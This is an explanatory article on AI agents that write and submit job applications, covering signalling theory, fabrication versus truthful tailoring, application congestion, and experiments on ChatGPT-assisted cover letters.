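# How AI agents acting for applicants should handle tailoring that weakens the signals employers rely on

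## What applications tell employers, and what an applicant's agent can change

An applicant's agent is an AI system that writes, and sometimes submits, applications for a person or a firm. These may be for a job, a university place, a research grant or a public contract. For example, an accountant looking for work might upload an accurate CV and ask an agent to send 300 applications this month, each tailored to its advertisement. The agent reads each advertisement, picks the relevant parts of her career, writes a letter connecting them to the job, and submits the application.

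The accountant could place her order today. Daniel Chait, who runs the hiring-software company Greenhouse, told Fortune (2026) that about $20 buys a tool that applies automatically to every job on Greenhouse. Loopcv's page *AI Job Application Agent* advertises a service that finds openings, adapts the CV, writes a cover letter for each and applies to dozens or hundreds of jobs a day. The page is a sales pitch and isn't evidence that the service gets anyone hired.

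Using the agent seems to benefit the accountant. At an hour a letter, 300 applications would take her seven and a half working weeks, so without the agent she would probably have applied to only ten or twenty employers. Those employers would have learned something from the fact that she chose them. Now that AI writing tools have spread among applicants, a letter that fits the job may come from almost anyone, and employers have more of them to read. The accountant may still be right to use the agent, since a generic letter looks worse among tailored ones. But if most accountants reason this way, employers lose a means of telling strong candidates from weak ones, and some strong candidates are worse off too. So how far should an agent go for its applicant when its help can also harm employers and other applicants?

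The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of US case law, uses "principal" for the person an agent acts for. The agent acts under the principal's control, owes the principal loyalty, and must follow the principal's lawful instructions. A third party is an outsider with whom the agent deals. Here the accountant is the principal and the employer is the third party. For job applications, the term "third party" also has to cover rival applicants, because the agent's work affects them even though the agent never contacts them.

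The language of legal agency applies to software more easily than its duties do. Legal agency requires the agent's consent, and it is unclear what would count as consent from a program. A human agent must also not help the principal's competitors unless the principal agrees, whereas a single AI model may well be writing for forty candidates for the same post.

An externality is a cost or benefit of a choice that falls on people who did not make the choice. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010) describes how decisions by consumers, investors and firms can affect people outside the transaction. *A Pigouvian Approach to Congestion in Matching Markets* (He and Magnac, 2018) applies the idea to applications. Employers and colleges must spend time and money to assess each candidate, so every extra application imposes a cost on them. Employers ask for applications but have no say in how many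 come. An extra application can also benefit the employer. The 212th employer on the accountant's list might be delighted to hire her and would otherwise never have heard of her, and He and Magnac accept that making applications costlier can prevent some good matches.

### What a reader tries to learn

An employer does not know how well a candidate will work, and may not find out for some time after hiring. In *Job Market Signaling*, the economist Michael Spence (1973) therefore described hiring as an investment under uncertainty, much like buying a lottery ticket. Before hiring, the employer can rely only on what it can observe. The applicant cannot change some of these characteristics, such as age, but she can change others, such as education, at a cost. Spence used the word "signal" only for those she can change. He argued that a signal separates candidates only if it costs the more productive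 ones less, counting time and mental strain as well as money. Spence thought the same analysis would apply to admissions and loans.

For applications, a signal can be defined slightly more narrowly as something an applicant does that is evidence of ability or interest because it is harder for some applicants than for others. Passing a hard professional exam is a signal, but writing "I am hard-working" is not, since anyone can type it.

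In hiring, applicants do the signalling. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001), announcing the economics prize that Spence shared, contrasted signalling with screening, in which the less informed side tries to extract information. For example, an insurer can offer a choice of contracts and learn about its customers from what they pick. In recruitment, "screening" usually means sorting applicants before any closer look, whether a recruiter makes a first pass through the applications or a program ranks them.

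Employers use applications to judge several things, including ability and fit. Someone can have one without the other, as an excellent corporate tax accountant may be the wrong hire for a small charity. *A candidate's guide to artificial intelligence (AI) in recruitment*, from the British government's recruitment site, Civil Service Careers, covers both. It asks for applications that help recruiters understand how a candidate's skills match the role, what motivates the candidate, and what the candidate has achieved and how.

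An applicant's interest matters to employers because they can't interview everyone. *Marketplaces, Markets, and Market Design* (Roth, 2018) describes university departments that hire new economists from hundreds of applicants and have time to interview only some of them. A department has to consider who is likely to accept an offer as well as whom it wants, because an interview with someone who will go elsewhere is wasted. Employers also look for care, meaning whether the applicant read the advertisement and answered what it asked. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) relies on this when it treats overlap between a letter and a job post as a sign of the writer's effort to address the employer's requirements.

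Employers used to be able to infer some of this information from the effort an applicant made. Judd Kessler, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, explains why in a column for Knowledge at Wharton. Strong candidates could write an impressive letter more easily, so the letter was evidence of quality. A detailed letter also took hours, so it was evidence of interest. Kessler told Gioino (2026), in *'AI killed the cover letter'*, that nobody could do that for every firm. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) similarly argues that workers well suited to a particular job could show it credibly by taking the trouble to customise their letter instead of sending a generic one. *Signal to noise in matching markets* (Weinberg and Zou, 2016) observes that even a bare application can carry information if it takes enough effort to make.

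Applications were becoming a weaker sign of interest long before language models. Roth traces this change in the hiring of economists to word processors and the internet, which made applying easier until an application by itself was no longer a strong sign of interest. Tailored letters remained informative for longer because someone still had to write them.

A covering letter was never a clean measure of an applicant, though. Spence noted that a characteristic can work as a signal for some jobs and not for others, and a good covering letter is better evidence about a copywriter than about an electrician. An hour for writing is also harder to find for someone who works nights and has small children than for someone with free evenings, and the employer has no reason to care about that difference. Handing the writing to AI may only replace one irrelevant skill with another. Qian and Yu (2026),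 in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, give the example of surgeons with similar records, whose skill at polishing a résumé with AI need not reflect their skill in surgery. They also grant that AI can help people communicate real strengths more clearly. If an accountant is good at accounts but bad at writing letters, her agent may help her give the employer a more accurate picture than she could alone.

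### From proofreading to fabrication

An agent can help with an application in very different ways. The table lists them roughly from the mildest to the most troubling, using the accountant's case.

| Kind of help | What the agent does | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Proofreading | Corrects spelling, grammar and muddled sentences | Presentation |
| Choosing true facts | Leads with her charity audits when a charity is hiring, and drops a summer job | Presentation |
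| Rewriting to match | Describes the same audits in the advertisement's terms and builds a letter around them | Presentation |
| Submitting at volume | Does all this for 300 employers | Volume |
| Fabrication | Adds a qualification, a result or a motive she does not have | Truth of the application |
| Text for screening software alone | Adds wording that serves to move a program's ranking and tells a human reader nothing | The sorting, and sometimes the truth as well |

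Tailoring means fitting a truthful application to a particular opening through the choice of content, order, emphasis and wording. Fabrication means claiming experience, skills, results or motives the applicant does not have. Volume, the number of applications sent, is independent of both, since an agent can send 300 copies of one honest CV or a single fabricated letter.

Typical cases of tailoring and fabrication are easy to tell apart, but borderline cases need some care. *Assessing Intentional Resume Deception* (Henle, Dineen and Duffy, 2017) divides deliberate résumé fraud into fabrication (a degree never earned, invented duties), embellishment (exaggerating something otherwise accurate, such as one's part in a project) and omission (hiding something relevant, such as a dismissal for misconduct). It doesn't count honest mistakes or leaving out immaterial details, such as an irrelevant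 short-term job.

So the agent may leave out the accountant's summer job. But if it changes "helped with the audit" to "led the audit", it claims experience the accountant lacks, which is fabrication however small the edit. Omissions are harder to classify. A CV that leaves out dates so that a recruiter will miss a two-year gap may contain no false sentence, but it is still meant to create a false belief, so it is not truthful in the sense that tailoring requires.

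Rewriting an application to match an advertisement brings a different temptation, because the applicant can turn the listed requirements into false claims. Henle and colleagues describe a trap from the early 1990s, in which the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey advertised for an electrician with experience of the "Sontag connector", a part that does not exist. Applicants claimed to know it anyway, and some listed projects on which they had used it. An agent told to satisfy every requirement would make the same kind of false claim faster than a person could. An agent required to be truthful has to leave the requirement unmet, or offer the applicant's closest real experience and describe it accurately.

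The accountant's CV is true, but her request looks less innocent when the agent has to write about her motives, since a cover letter usually also says something about the employer. If the agent writes "You are my first choice" in all 300 letters, at least 299 of them will be false. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) uses that sentence as an example of a claim that is not credible in a cover letter, so perhaps few readers would be fooled, but it is still fabrication. The agent also can't honestly claim that she has admired all 300 employers her whole life, though it can honestly explain in each letter how her experience bears on the job.

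Some institutions restrict how applicants use AI even when the application is true. Civil Service Careers lets candidates use AI to pick out the relevant skills in a job advertisement and to structure their own examples, but forbids them to inflate or invent experience or paste in generic answers. The Judicial Appointments Commission, which selects judges in England and Wales, is stricter. Its guidance, *Using artificial intelligence (AI)*, lets candidates use AI to improve the grammar, clarity and structure of examples they have already written, but not to create content for them, and a breach can lead to disqualification. A letter that an agent wrote from a true CV would break this rule even if every word were accurate.

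If an advertisement lists "financial reporting" and the accountant's CV has "year-end accounts", using the employer's term is ordinary rewriting, because it helps both screening software and human readers find a skill she has. Text becomes a problem when its only purpose is to change what the software does. A rough test is whether the applicant would be comfortable if the recruiter read the passage and knew why it was there.

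### False beliefs, worn-out signals and congestion

People who complain about AI-written applications often run three harms together, and each can occur without the others.

One problem is a false belief about a particular applicant. A single application can cause it, regardless of what anyone else sends. If the accountant claims a qualification she never earned, the employer may hire the wrong person and an honest rival may lose the job. An agent makes such false claims easier and may make them without the applicant noticing, but people made them for decades without agents.

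A signal can also lose its meaning for everyone without anyone lying. Kessler, who has hired research assistants for 15 years, told Gioino that all of his best cover letters had arrived in the last 12 months, with applicants suddenly referring to his papers. Those references may be accurate. They used to help him find the truly motivated students, but now everybody includes them. No single applicant caused this or could undo it by leaving the references out. It also hurts a student who did read the papers and spent an evening on the letter, because, as Cui and colleagues point out, a reader usually cannot tell which letters had AI help.

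Congestion is the third harm. Roth defines it as having more time-consuming activities than fit easily into the time available. It depends on the number of applications and hardly at all on their wording. *Congestion and signaling in the job market* (2025) reproduces his remark to Business Insider that the effort of sending applications was falling faster than the time needed to process them. Suppose a recruiter gives each application two minutes on a first reading. The accountant's 300 applications then take ten hours of recruiters' time, and since she can take only one job, at least 299 of those readings cannot end in a hire. Spread over 300 employers, the burden is too small for any one of them to notice, but it becomes serious when thousands of applicants do the same.

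The harms can occur separately. A handwritten letter that claims an invented degree creates a false belief but does no other significant harm. If a thousand people each use an agent to write one truthful, tailored letter to the employer they most want, employers can no longer treat tailoring as a sign of effort, but the number of applications need not rise. One-click submission of plain, honest CVs causes congestion without any tailoring.

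Fixing one harm may therefore leave the others in place. Checking every claim against the applicant's records would keep employers from forming false beliefs, but it would not reduce how much they have to read. Limiting how many applications each person may send would reduce the reading, but the letters could still make every applicant look equally devoted. Most people would first ask an agent not to invent anything, and an agent that follows this rule can still do nearly everything the accountant ordered.

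## Theory: when cheap tailoring destroys information and when it does not

An agent can remove the information employers used to get from a tailored letter even if it invents nothing. Whether it does depends on why the letter was informative. The oldest explanation is Spence's, that weak applicants don't write such a letter because it takes more effort than it is worth to them.

### Spence's model in numbers

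In a made-up example, half of all applicants are strong, meaning their work is worth 100 to an employer, and half are weak, with work worth 40. Employers can't tell them apart in advance. Competition for staff makes employers pay each worker what they expect the worker's work to be worth, so if applications carried no information, they would pay everyone the average, 70.

Now suppose applicants can write tailored letters. Including time and effort, a letter costs a strong applicant 10 and a weak applicant 70, perhaps because someone with little relevant experience has to search much harder for anything true to say. Employers believe that only strong applicants tailor, so they pay 100 to anyone who sends a tailored letter and 40 to anyone who doesn't. A strong applicant nets 90 by writing and 40 by not writing, so he writes. A weak applicant would net only 30 by writing, so he doesn't. The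 employers' belief is therefore correct, and the work they see from the people they hire confirms it.

Economists call this a separating equilibrium, a stable state in which strong and weak applicants behave differently, so employers can tell them apart. In Spence's account, employers' beliefs determine pay, and pay determines who signals. The equilibrium is stable because the people employers hire turn out as expected, so employers have no reason to change their beliefs.

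The letter raises pay by 60, so it separates the two groups only if it costs strong applicants less than 60 and weak applicants more than 60. Costing the weak more than the strong isn't enough. If a tool halved both costs, to 5 and 35, the letter would still cost weak applicants seven times as much, but they would now gain by writing it.

Suppose applicants' agents cut the cost of a tailored letter to 1 for everyone. At the old rates of pay, a weak applicant would net 99 by sending one, so weak applicants start sending them too. Employers discover that applicants who send tailored letters are now worth 70 on average, and they cut the pay to 70. Everyone sends a letter and nets 69. This is a pooling equilibrium, a stable state in which all applicants behave alike. Employers can't use the letters to tell strong applicants from weak ones, even though no applicant has lied.

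Spence found the same possibility in his example of education as a signal. Everyone might acquire it because employers expected it, even though employers could learn nothing from it about who was productive. Tailored letters could also become what he called "stable prerequisites for jobs that convey no information".

### Who gains and who loses

How much an applicant loses by refusing to tailor depends on how employers interpret a plain application. If they take it as a sign of weakness, they pay the applicant 40, which is 29 less than the applicant would net by tailoring. If they now ignore letters, the applicant loses nothing by refusing and saves the 1 that tailoring costs.

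Employers might be slow to move from the harsher view to the milder one. If every applicant tailors, employers receive no plain applications that could prove the harsher view wrong. Spence made this point about the reverse case, in which nobody signals, so the employer's beliefs about signallers go untested. An employer that rejects every plain application has the same problem even when a few arrive, because it never finds out how good those applicants were.

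Applicants gain on average when the signal collapses. While the letter worked, the strong netted 90 and the weak 40, an average of 65. Afterwards both net 69, so the strong lose 21 and the weak gain 29. Total pay before costs is unchanged, but applicants now spend an average of 1 each on letters instead of 5. Galdin and Silbert estimated a much richer model of this kind and also found that strong workers lose and that the savings from writing being free offset part of workers' losses.

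This average depends on everyone getting a job. If all 2,000 applicants in a market go to work anyway, telling them apart only changes who earns what. Most employers, however, have one vacancy and many applicants. A working signal lets such an employer pick a strong applicant, worth 100, instead of picking at random and getting someone worth 70 on average. Spence accepted that a signal has social value when it helps put the right people in the right jobs, even if it adds nothing to anyone's productivity. The economy may lose less than 30 per vacancy without the signal, because the strong applicant this employer missed may do equally good work elsewhere.

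### One user and a widely used model

Agents reach some applicants before others. Suppose every strong applicant writes a tailored letter, and a share *s* of the weak applicants have an agent that lets them do the same. The other weak applicants still face a cost of 70 and stay out. The average worth of an applicant who sends a tailored letter is then

(100 + 40*s*) / (1 + *s*).

This figure is 100 when no weak applicants use an agent, 94.5 when a tenth do, 80 when half do, and 70 when all do.

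With 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak applicants, the first weak applicant to get an agent lowers each strong applicant's pay from 100 to 99.94, a loss nobody would notice. Together, though, the strong applicants lose about 60, and the user's pay rises by the same amount. The amounts match because employers pay the group what it is worth in total, so any extra pay for one applicant comes from the others. Philosophers disagree about how much a harm spread so thinly should count.

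The developer of a widely used model faces a different calculation, because it makes a policy-level choice about how the model answers everyone who makes a certain request. If half of all weak applicants would use that model and have no substitute, the decision to write their letters lowers the figure from 100 to 80.

A developer that holds back early could preserve more information than one that holds back after its competitors have served most of the market. Giving agents to the first tenth of weak users lowers the figure by 5.5, but if half of them already have agents, another tenth lowers it only from 80 to 77.5. If the applicants a developer turns away go to a competitor, however, *s* does not change and holding back preserves no information.

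### When imitation gets cheaper but not free

An agent that costs everyone 1 is an extreme case. Real tools may leave weak applicants with more editing and checking to do than strong applicants. In *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling*, Vaccari (2026) models this difference and finds that employers may keep all, some, or none of the information.

Tailoring can destroy part of the information in a letter. Suppose a clumsy tool lets weak applicants produce a good letter for 35, while strong applicants still write their own for 10. If no weak applicants wrote, a letter would earn 100, and a weak applicant could net 65 by sending one. If all of them wrote, a letter would earn only 70, and they would net 35, less than the 40 they get by staying out. The market settles where five in seven weak applicants write. A letter then earns 75, and a weak applicant nets 40 whether he writes or not. Vaccari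 calls this partial pooling. In this example, the strong net 65 instead of 90, and the weak are no better off than before the tool existed.

Employers can also respond by asking for more writing. Suppose the tool cuts the cost of a letter to 8 for strong applicants and 21 for weak ones. One letter no longer separates the groups, and neither do two, since two cost the weak only 42 and they stand to gain 60. Requiring three pieces of writing separates them again, because three cost the weak 63. Employers then know as much as they did before, but strong applicants are worse off even though each piece costs them less, because three pieces cost them 24 and one unaided letter used to cost them 10. Vaccari proves more generally that AI assistance can lower welfare even when applicants' ability remains fully visible.

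| Cost per letter (strong, weak) | Who tailors | Pay with tailoring | Strong net | Weak net | Average net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 70 | The strong | 100 | 90 | 40 | 65 |
| 8, 21, with three pieces required | The strong | 100 | 76 | 40 | 58 |
| 10, 35 | The strong and five in seven of the weak | 75 | 65 | 40 | 52.5 |
| 1, 1 | Everyone | 70 | 69 | 69 | 69 |

Applicants do worst on average in the middle two rows, so tools that make imitation moderately easy can be worse for them than tools that make it almost effortless. The last row isn't necessarily best overall, because the averages leave out what a good match is worth to an employer with a single vacancy.

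In Vaccari's model, a company that sells these tools can profit from making its product better for weaker applicants, because stronger applicants then have to produce more to stand out and buy more assistance to do it. Some of what applicants spend becomes the company's income and so isn't wasted, but their effort and the computing power are used up.

Asking applicants for more writing stops working when an agent writes for all of them at the same price, because a hundred letters then cost a weak applicant no more than a strong one. Employers need a different kind of evidence, such as Vaccari's example of a supervised work trial, where AI is less able to stand in for the applicant. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about performance tests. If employers don't change how they evaluate candidates, the tests no longer distinguish strong candidates from weak ones at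 all (complete pooling). Employers may be able to tell them apart again by giving more weight to creative work than to routine execution, but only while strong candidates are better than AI at the creative work.

### When applicants differ in skill at applying

Applicants in Spence's example differ only in how good they are at the job, but real applicants also differ in how good they are at applying. In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) distinguish a person's "natural action", what she would do if nobody were judging her, from her "gaming ability", how easily she can improve on that action to impress an employer. The employer sees only the result. If a letter scores 80, its author might be a careful person who made little special effort or a careless one who is good at writing for recruiters. As the stakes rise or manipulation gets easier, the score reveals more about gaming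 ability and less about what the employer wants to know.

A simple version of this appears in Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*:

observed score = natural score + *m* × *β* × gaming ability.

Here *β* is the weight the reader gives to the score, and *m* is how strongly applicants in general respond to that weight. If everyone has the same gaming ability, each score rises by the same amount, and the reader can subtract that amount without losing information. The score becomes less informative when applicants differ in gaming ability in ways the reader can't see.

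This result differs from the earlier example, in which information vanished because everyone had the same cheap agent. The two models describe different kinds of help. An agent that adds ten points to every letter's score preserves the ranking, but one that replaces every letter with its own, all scoring 90, erases it. Light proofreading is probably closer to the first kind, and writing a letter from a CV and a job advertisement is closer to the second.

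Help of the first kind does the most harm when only some applicants use it. If an agent adds the same number of points for everyone who uses it, the reader is least certain who got the extra points when half of applicants use it, and that uncertainty disappears when all of them do. An agent that everyone can afford could make applications fairer than when only some people had help from a careers adviser or a well-read parent.

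Qian and Yu consider applicants who have the same credentials but differ more and more in their skill at manipulation. In the limit, an employer can do no better than to ignore the written material and choose on credentials and work history alone. They call this "strategic feature collapse" and prove it for every possible screening rule, including randomised ones. Their argument no longer applies when manipulation gets easier for everyone by the same amount, because the spread in skill stays the same.

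People with real ability but thin CVs lose the most when employers go back to relying on credentials. Qian and Yu find that while written material still has some value, employers can keep much of it by admitting applicants with strong records directly and letting some of the others qualify through a demanding written submission. Their result assumes that, among people with similar records, skill at manipulation is unrelated to hidden quality. They acknowledge evidence that AI helps weaker applicants most, which would violate that assumption.

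Employers can also protect some of the information in letters by giving them less weight than the data appear to justify. In an illustration from Frankel and Kartik, an employer that keeps adjusting to the latest data might settle on a weight of 0.7. It would do better to commit to 0.6, because applicants would then gain less from gaming their letters and do less of it. The letters would become more informative, and the data would appear to justify a weight of about 0.75. The employer would have to stay at 0.6 anyway, leaving some useful information unused.

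The benefit is small. With those numbers, if quality and gaming ability are unrelated, the average squared error falls from about 30% of the variance in quality to about 27%. Competition makes even this hard to get. Frankel and Kartik note that one bank that underuses credit data merely puts itself at a disadvantage to other banks, and the same should hold for an employer that underuses letters while its rivals don't.

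### When AI help makes screening more accurate

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* (Cowgill, Hernández-Lagos and Wright, 2026) shows that AI can also give employers more information, whereas in the cases so far it has left them with the same or less. In the paper's model, the quality of a pitch, such as a cover letter, is the sum of the writer's effort, her expertise, the boost she gets from AI, and chance. The employer knows that AI is available but not how much it helped any particular writer. The effect on the employer's information depends on whether experts or non-experts get the larger boost.

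The employer makes more mistakes if non-experts gain more, because their letters catch up with the experts', and fewer if experts gain a lot more, because the gap widens. An extremely large advantage for non-experts could in principle also reduce mistakes, since the experts would then be the ones with bad letters, but Cowgill and colleagues think this is unlikely in practice. Their experiments found examples of the first two cases, with screening getting worse overall but better for writers from non-English-speaking countries.

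One of their illustrations is an informal test by Cleo Abram, who makes popular science videos. She and a professional artist each made pictures with and without an AI image generator, and 3,000 people rated the results without knowing whose they were. The AI improved both people's work, but the artist's more, because the artist could give it precise instructions about technique and art history.

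The advantage for experts has to be fairly large before employers benefit. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?* includes a figure in which expertise and chance each have a variance of 1 and the AI boost has a variance of 2. The employer's average squared error is 0.5 without AI. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.75, because AI that helps experts no more than others adds variation that has nothing to do with the job. The error falls below 0.5 only if the correlation between boost and expertise exceeds about 0.44.

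If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the same numbers give letters that vary more in quality (the variance doubles from 2 to 4) but are less informative. This counts against the common worry that AI is harmful because it makes all letters sound alike. It also means an employer shouldn't take variety in its applications as a sign that they are still informative.

The model doesn't distinguish truthful tailoring from fabrication, but it suggests a reason to care about the difference beyond the harm to one deceived employer. An agent that fabricates helps applicants with little relevant experience the most, because it can write a fine paragraph about charity audits for someone who has never done one. A truthful agent can write that paragraph only for applicants who have done such audits, like the accountant. Requiring truth should therefore shift the benefit of tailoring towards applicants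 with relevant experience. Whether the shift is large enough is an empirical question, since a truthful agent also gives fluent prose to weak applicants whose clumsy letters used to reveal their weakness.

### Why no applicant can restore the signal alone

Once everyone tailors, an individual who dislikes the result can do very little about it. In the earlier example, 1,000 strong and 1,000 weak applicants all have agents and net 69 each. A strong applicant who sends a plain CV on principle gets 40 if employers read it as a sign of weakness. She also slightly lowers the average worth of the group that still tailors, so everyone in it, including the other strong applicants, loses about 0.015. If she writes a tailored letter by hand instead, it costs her 10 and the employer can't tell it from an agent's, so she nets 60. A weak applicant who abstains makes tailored letters a little more informative,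 but he gives up 29 to raise everyone else's pay by about 0.015.

In Spence's model, signalling could leave everyone worse off than no signalling at all, even though, as he wrote, "no one is acting irrationally as an individual". He also identified an externality, in which one person's decision to signal changes the evidence from which employers form their beliefs, and those beliefs set the pay of later applicants.

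*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025), which models the market for pre-doctoral research jobs, describes the result as an arms race with the structure of a prisoner's dilemma. Each applicant adopts AI because it is the better choice for her, and competition then cancels the gains. Two equally good accountants applying for the same post face the same dilemma. If neither tailors, each has an even chance. If only one does, her chance might rise to 80%, leaving the other with 20%. Each is therefore better off tailoring, whatever the other does. But if both tailor, their chances are even again and both have spent the effort.

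The prisoner's dilemma fits evenly matched rivals better than a whole market. In a prisoner's dilemma, everyone would prefer that nobody used an agent, but weak applicants in the worked example gain 29 when the signal collapses and would have no reason to join a pact against agents. Applicants who use agents also waste little effort competing. Two accountants who each press a button waste less time than two who each spend an evening on a letter. When tailoring takes almost no effort, most of the harm falls on employers, who know less about applicants, and on strong applicants, who used to benefit from being recognised.

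Employers may not correct this problem on their own. Qian and Yu point out that an employer that cares only about whom it hires is indifferent between a rule that requires burdensome written material and one that doesn't, if both select the same people. It can keep requiring letters that no longer affect its choices, because the burden falls on applicants.

### Congestion when applications are free

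The number of applications creates a similar problem. According to *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets*, when one more application takes almost no effort or money, applicants apply for as many jobs as they can and congest the market.

Suppose there are 1,000 applicants and 1,000 employers, and each employer has time to read 50 applications. If every applicant sends 50, each employer receives 50 on average and can read them all. If every applicant gets an agent and sends 300, each employer receives 300 and reads one in six. Each applicant still has 50 applications read, as before. But nobody goes back to sending 50, because an applicant who did so alone would have only about eight read.

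When an applicant could send only 50 applications, she had to leave out 950 employers, so an employer could assume that the people who applied to it had some reason to. An application can show interest, though not ability, even when it takes two people the same hour, because only the one who wants the job will think it worth the time. When applying takes only a second, both apply. Each employer still reads 50 applications, but it must now choose them by chance or with a crude filter, whereas applicants used to do some of that sorting by choosing where to apply.

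Economists treat congestion from applications as a market failure. *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (2026), a paper on freight markets, cites 2021 work by Arnosti and colleagues showing that this congestion reduces welfare on matching platforms, and that limiting or redirecting applications restores it.

The net effect is less clear when agents search for jobs as well as write applications. *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025) leaves open whether congestion could erase the gains from easier search. It distinguishes agents that search the open world on people's behalf from platforms where AI stand-ins for both sides could look for the best match with almost no effort. On such a platform, recruiters would spend no time on an application until the software had found a promising match.

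## Controlled experiments on AI-assisted applications

In theory, AI can make applications either less or more informative, depending on which applicants gain most from it. Several research teams have tested which happens by having people write applications with and without AI help and asking others to judge the applications.

### Telling experts from non-experts

*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* contains the most direct test. In 2023 Bo Cowgill, Pablo Hernández-Lagos and Nataliya Langburd Wright recruited 343 people online to write pitches. About half played job applicants. They had worked in either data science or management consulting, but not both, and each pitched for a job in both fields. The rest were entrepreneurs with experience of either retail or education, who pitched a new business in each sector. Everyone first wrote unaided and could then use ChatGPT to rewrite the pitch, so each person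 produced two pitches in a familiar field and two in an unfamiliar one.

The researchers then gave eight randomly chosen pitches to each of 801 evaluators who had hired or invested in the relevant field, and told them which ones ChatGPT had helped with. For each pitch, the evaluator estimated the probability that the writer had experience in the field, choosing one of five bands from 0–20% to 80–100%. "Expertise" here means past experience, which the researchers already knew, rather than how well someone would do the job.

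When writers could use ChatGPT, evaluators' uncertainty in screening rose by 4% and the error in their estimates rose by 9%. Both figures come from averaging logarithms, which gives small errors a lot of weight. The plain average of the squared error rose by only about 1%, which could easily be chance.

The counts behind these averages explain the difference. Without ChatGPT, evaluators were confidently right on 22% of pitches (they chose the extreme band on the correct side) and confidently wrong on 17%. With ChatGPT, the figures were 19% and 16%. Evaluators chose the extreme bands less often, and their confidently right judgements fell more than their confidently wrong ones.

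Even without ChatGPT, they were not good at the task. Their average squared error was 0.30, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering "50%" every time. The experiment therefore shows a weak signal getting somewhat weaker, which is far less than the complete collapse in Spence's model.

Evaluators rated the ChatGPT pitches slightly higher, at 2.91 out of 5 on average compared with 2.83 for pitches written without it, and the ratings varied less. But they put the average chance that a writer was an expert at 45% in both cases. They seem to have discounted the extra polish without being able to tell which writers had needed it.

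*Does AI Cheapen Talk?* found that non-experts gained slightly more from ChatGPT than experts did, but with only borderline statistical confidence (p = 0.07). The results are much clearer when the writers are split by country, with non-experts gaining more among those from English-speaking countries and experts gaining more among those from other countries. The researchers suggest that someone who has spent a career in education knows the English names of its software and methods even if her general English is poor, so she can direct ChatGPT better than a newcomer can. On the measure that gave the 9% figure, errors rose by nearly a fifth for the English-speaking group and fell by about a sixth for the other. On the measure of evaluators' uncertainty, the difference between the groups was too small to be sure of.

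The researchers asked everyone to appear expert whether or not they were, so half the pitches came from non-experts posing as experts. The 4–9% figure therefore covers both truthful tailoring and bluffing, and truthful tailoring alone might do less damage. Every ChatGPT pitch was also a second draft, so some of the improvement in quality may have come from the chance to revise.

### Better letters, but no more interviews

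*Labor Market Signals*, by Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, reports an experiment closer to real recruitment. In spring 2024, 137 job-seeking students at two Dutch universities each spent about an hour writing a cover letter for an entry-level job at Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers randomly gave some of them access to ChatGPT and a ten-minute lesson in using it. The others got a lesson in using LinkedIn and worked on computers that blocked AI tools. Two recruiters from the relevant company graded each application without knowing about the two groups. The students weren't guaranteed jobs, but the three best letters won cash prizes and recruiters could ask to meet promising students.

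ChatGPT raised the overall grade of the letters by 0.22 standard deviations, which was statistically significant only at the 10% level. The gain was larger, 0.32 standard deviations, for letters at the 10th percentile. For introductions, the gain fell from 0.43 at the 10th percentile to 0.08 at the 90th. Weaker letters therefore moved closer to stronger ones, as in the other experiment, which had English-speaking writers.

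Recruiters were no more inclined to interview the students who had used ChatGPT. To find out why, the researchers compared the parts of the letter that ChatGPT improved with the parts linked to a higher chance of an interview. Asterisks in the table mark results that are statistically significant at the 5% level.

| Part of the letter | Effect of ChatGPT on its grade (standard deviations) | Strength of link with interview chances |
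|---|---|---|
| Layout and clarity | 0.16 | 0.53* |
| Introduction | 0.25* | 0.29 |
| Experience | 0.08 | 0.40 |
| Motivation | 0.15 | 0.82* |
| Closing | 0.28* | 0.47 |

ChatGPT clearly improved the introduction and the closing, the most standard parts of a cover letter. Recruiters cared most about motivation, where the improvement was smaller and might be due to chance. Students asked ChatGPT for help with the content of the motivation section in about seven out of ten conversations, so the smaller improvement wasn't because they forgot to ask.

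Clarity didn't improve much either. ChatGPT cut language errors from about twelve a letter to fewer than eight, but it also used longer words, which made the text harder to read.

This explanation is plausible, but 137 students are too few to establish it. A good closing is linked to interviews nearly as strongly as clarity is, though that link is less certain. The study also doesn't rule out an effect of ChatGPT on interviews. The estimated effect is close to zero, but the margin of error is so wide that ChatGPT could have more than doubled a student's odds of a likely interview or cut them by more than half.

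The students also used GPT-3.5, a free model that was already behind the best ones at the time. It was weak at explaining convincingly why an applicant wanted a particular job. The letters Kessler has recently received from applicants, which now all refer to his papers, suggest that newer tools are better at this. If so, an agent today might well raise an applicant's chance of an interview by imitating the part of the letter that recruiters rely on most.

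### When recruiters know that AI helped

In a second experiment, Abbas Nejad and colleagues hired 401 recruiters online to grade five letters each. The letters came from a set of twelve by students in the first experiment, six written with access to ChatGPT and six without. The researchers told one group of recruiters nothing about AI. They told a second group that ChatGPT had helped with some of the letters and asked them to guess which. They told the third group which letters ChatGPT had helped with.

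Recruiters' guesses were right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and recruiters who felt more confident were no more accurate. Telling recruiters that some of the letters involved ChatGPT didn't change the grades they gave, perhaps because they already assumed that 61% of applicants used such tools.

In this experiment, recruiters who knew exactly which letters involved ChatGPT were more willing than those who had to guess to interview students who had written without it. Disclosure brought no visible penalty for the students who had used it.

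The reward was largest for the top third of letters, but that group contained only four, two of each kind. Even recruiters who had heard nothing about AI graded the two ChatGPT letters about half a standard deviation lower than the other two, so those letters may simply have been worse. When the comparison is with these recruiters, the overall reward is significant only at the 10% level.

Even if the reward is real, a strong applicant can't get it just by writing her own letter. She could state in the letter that she wrote it herself, but so could an applicant whose agent wrote every word. She would need a way to prove she wrote it, or a disclosure rule that most people obeyed.

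Abbas Nejad and colleagues also used their results to estimate how much AI letters might reduce output in an economy where the best workers should end up at the best firms. In their model, mismatches lower it by about 0.4% when half of applicants use AI and by up to 0.8% when about 80% do. The loss shrinks as AI use rises further and disappears when everyone uses it, because employers then know that every letter was written with AI and can correct for it.

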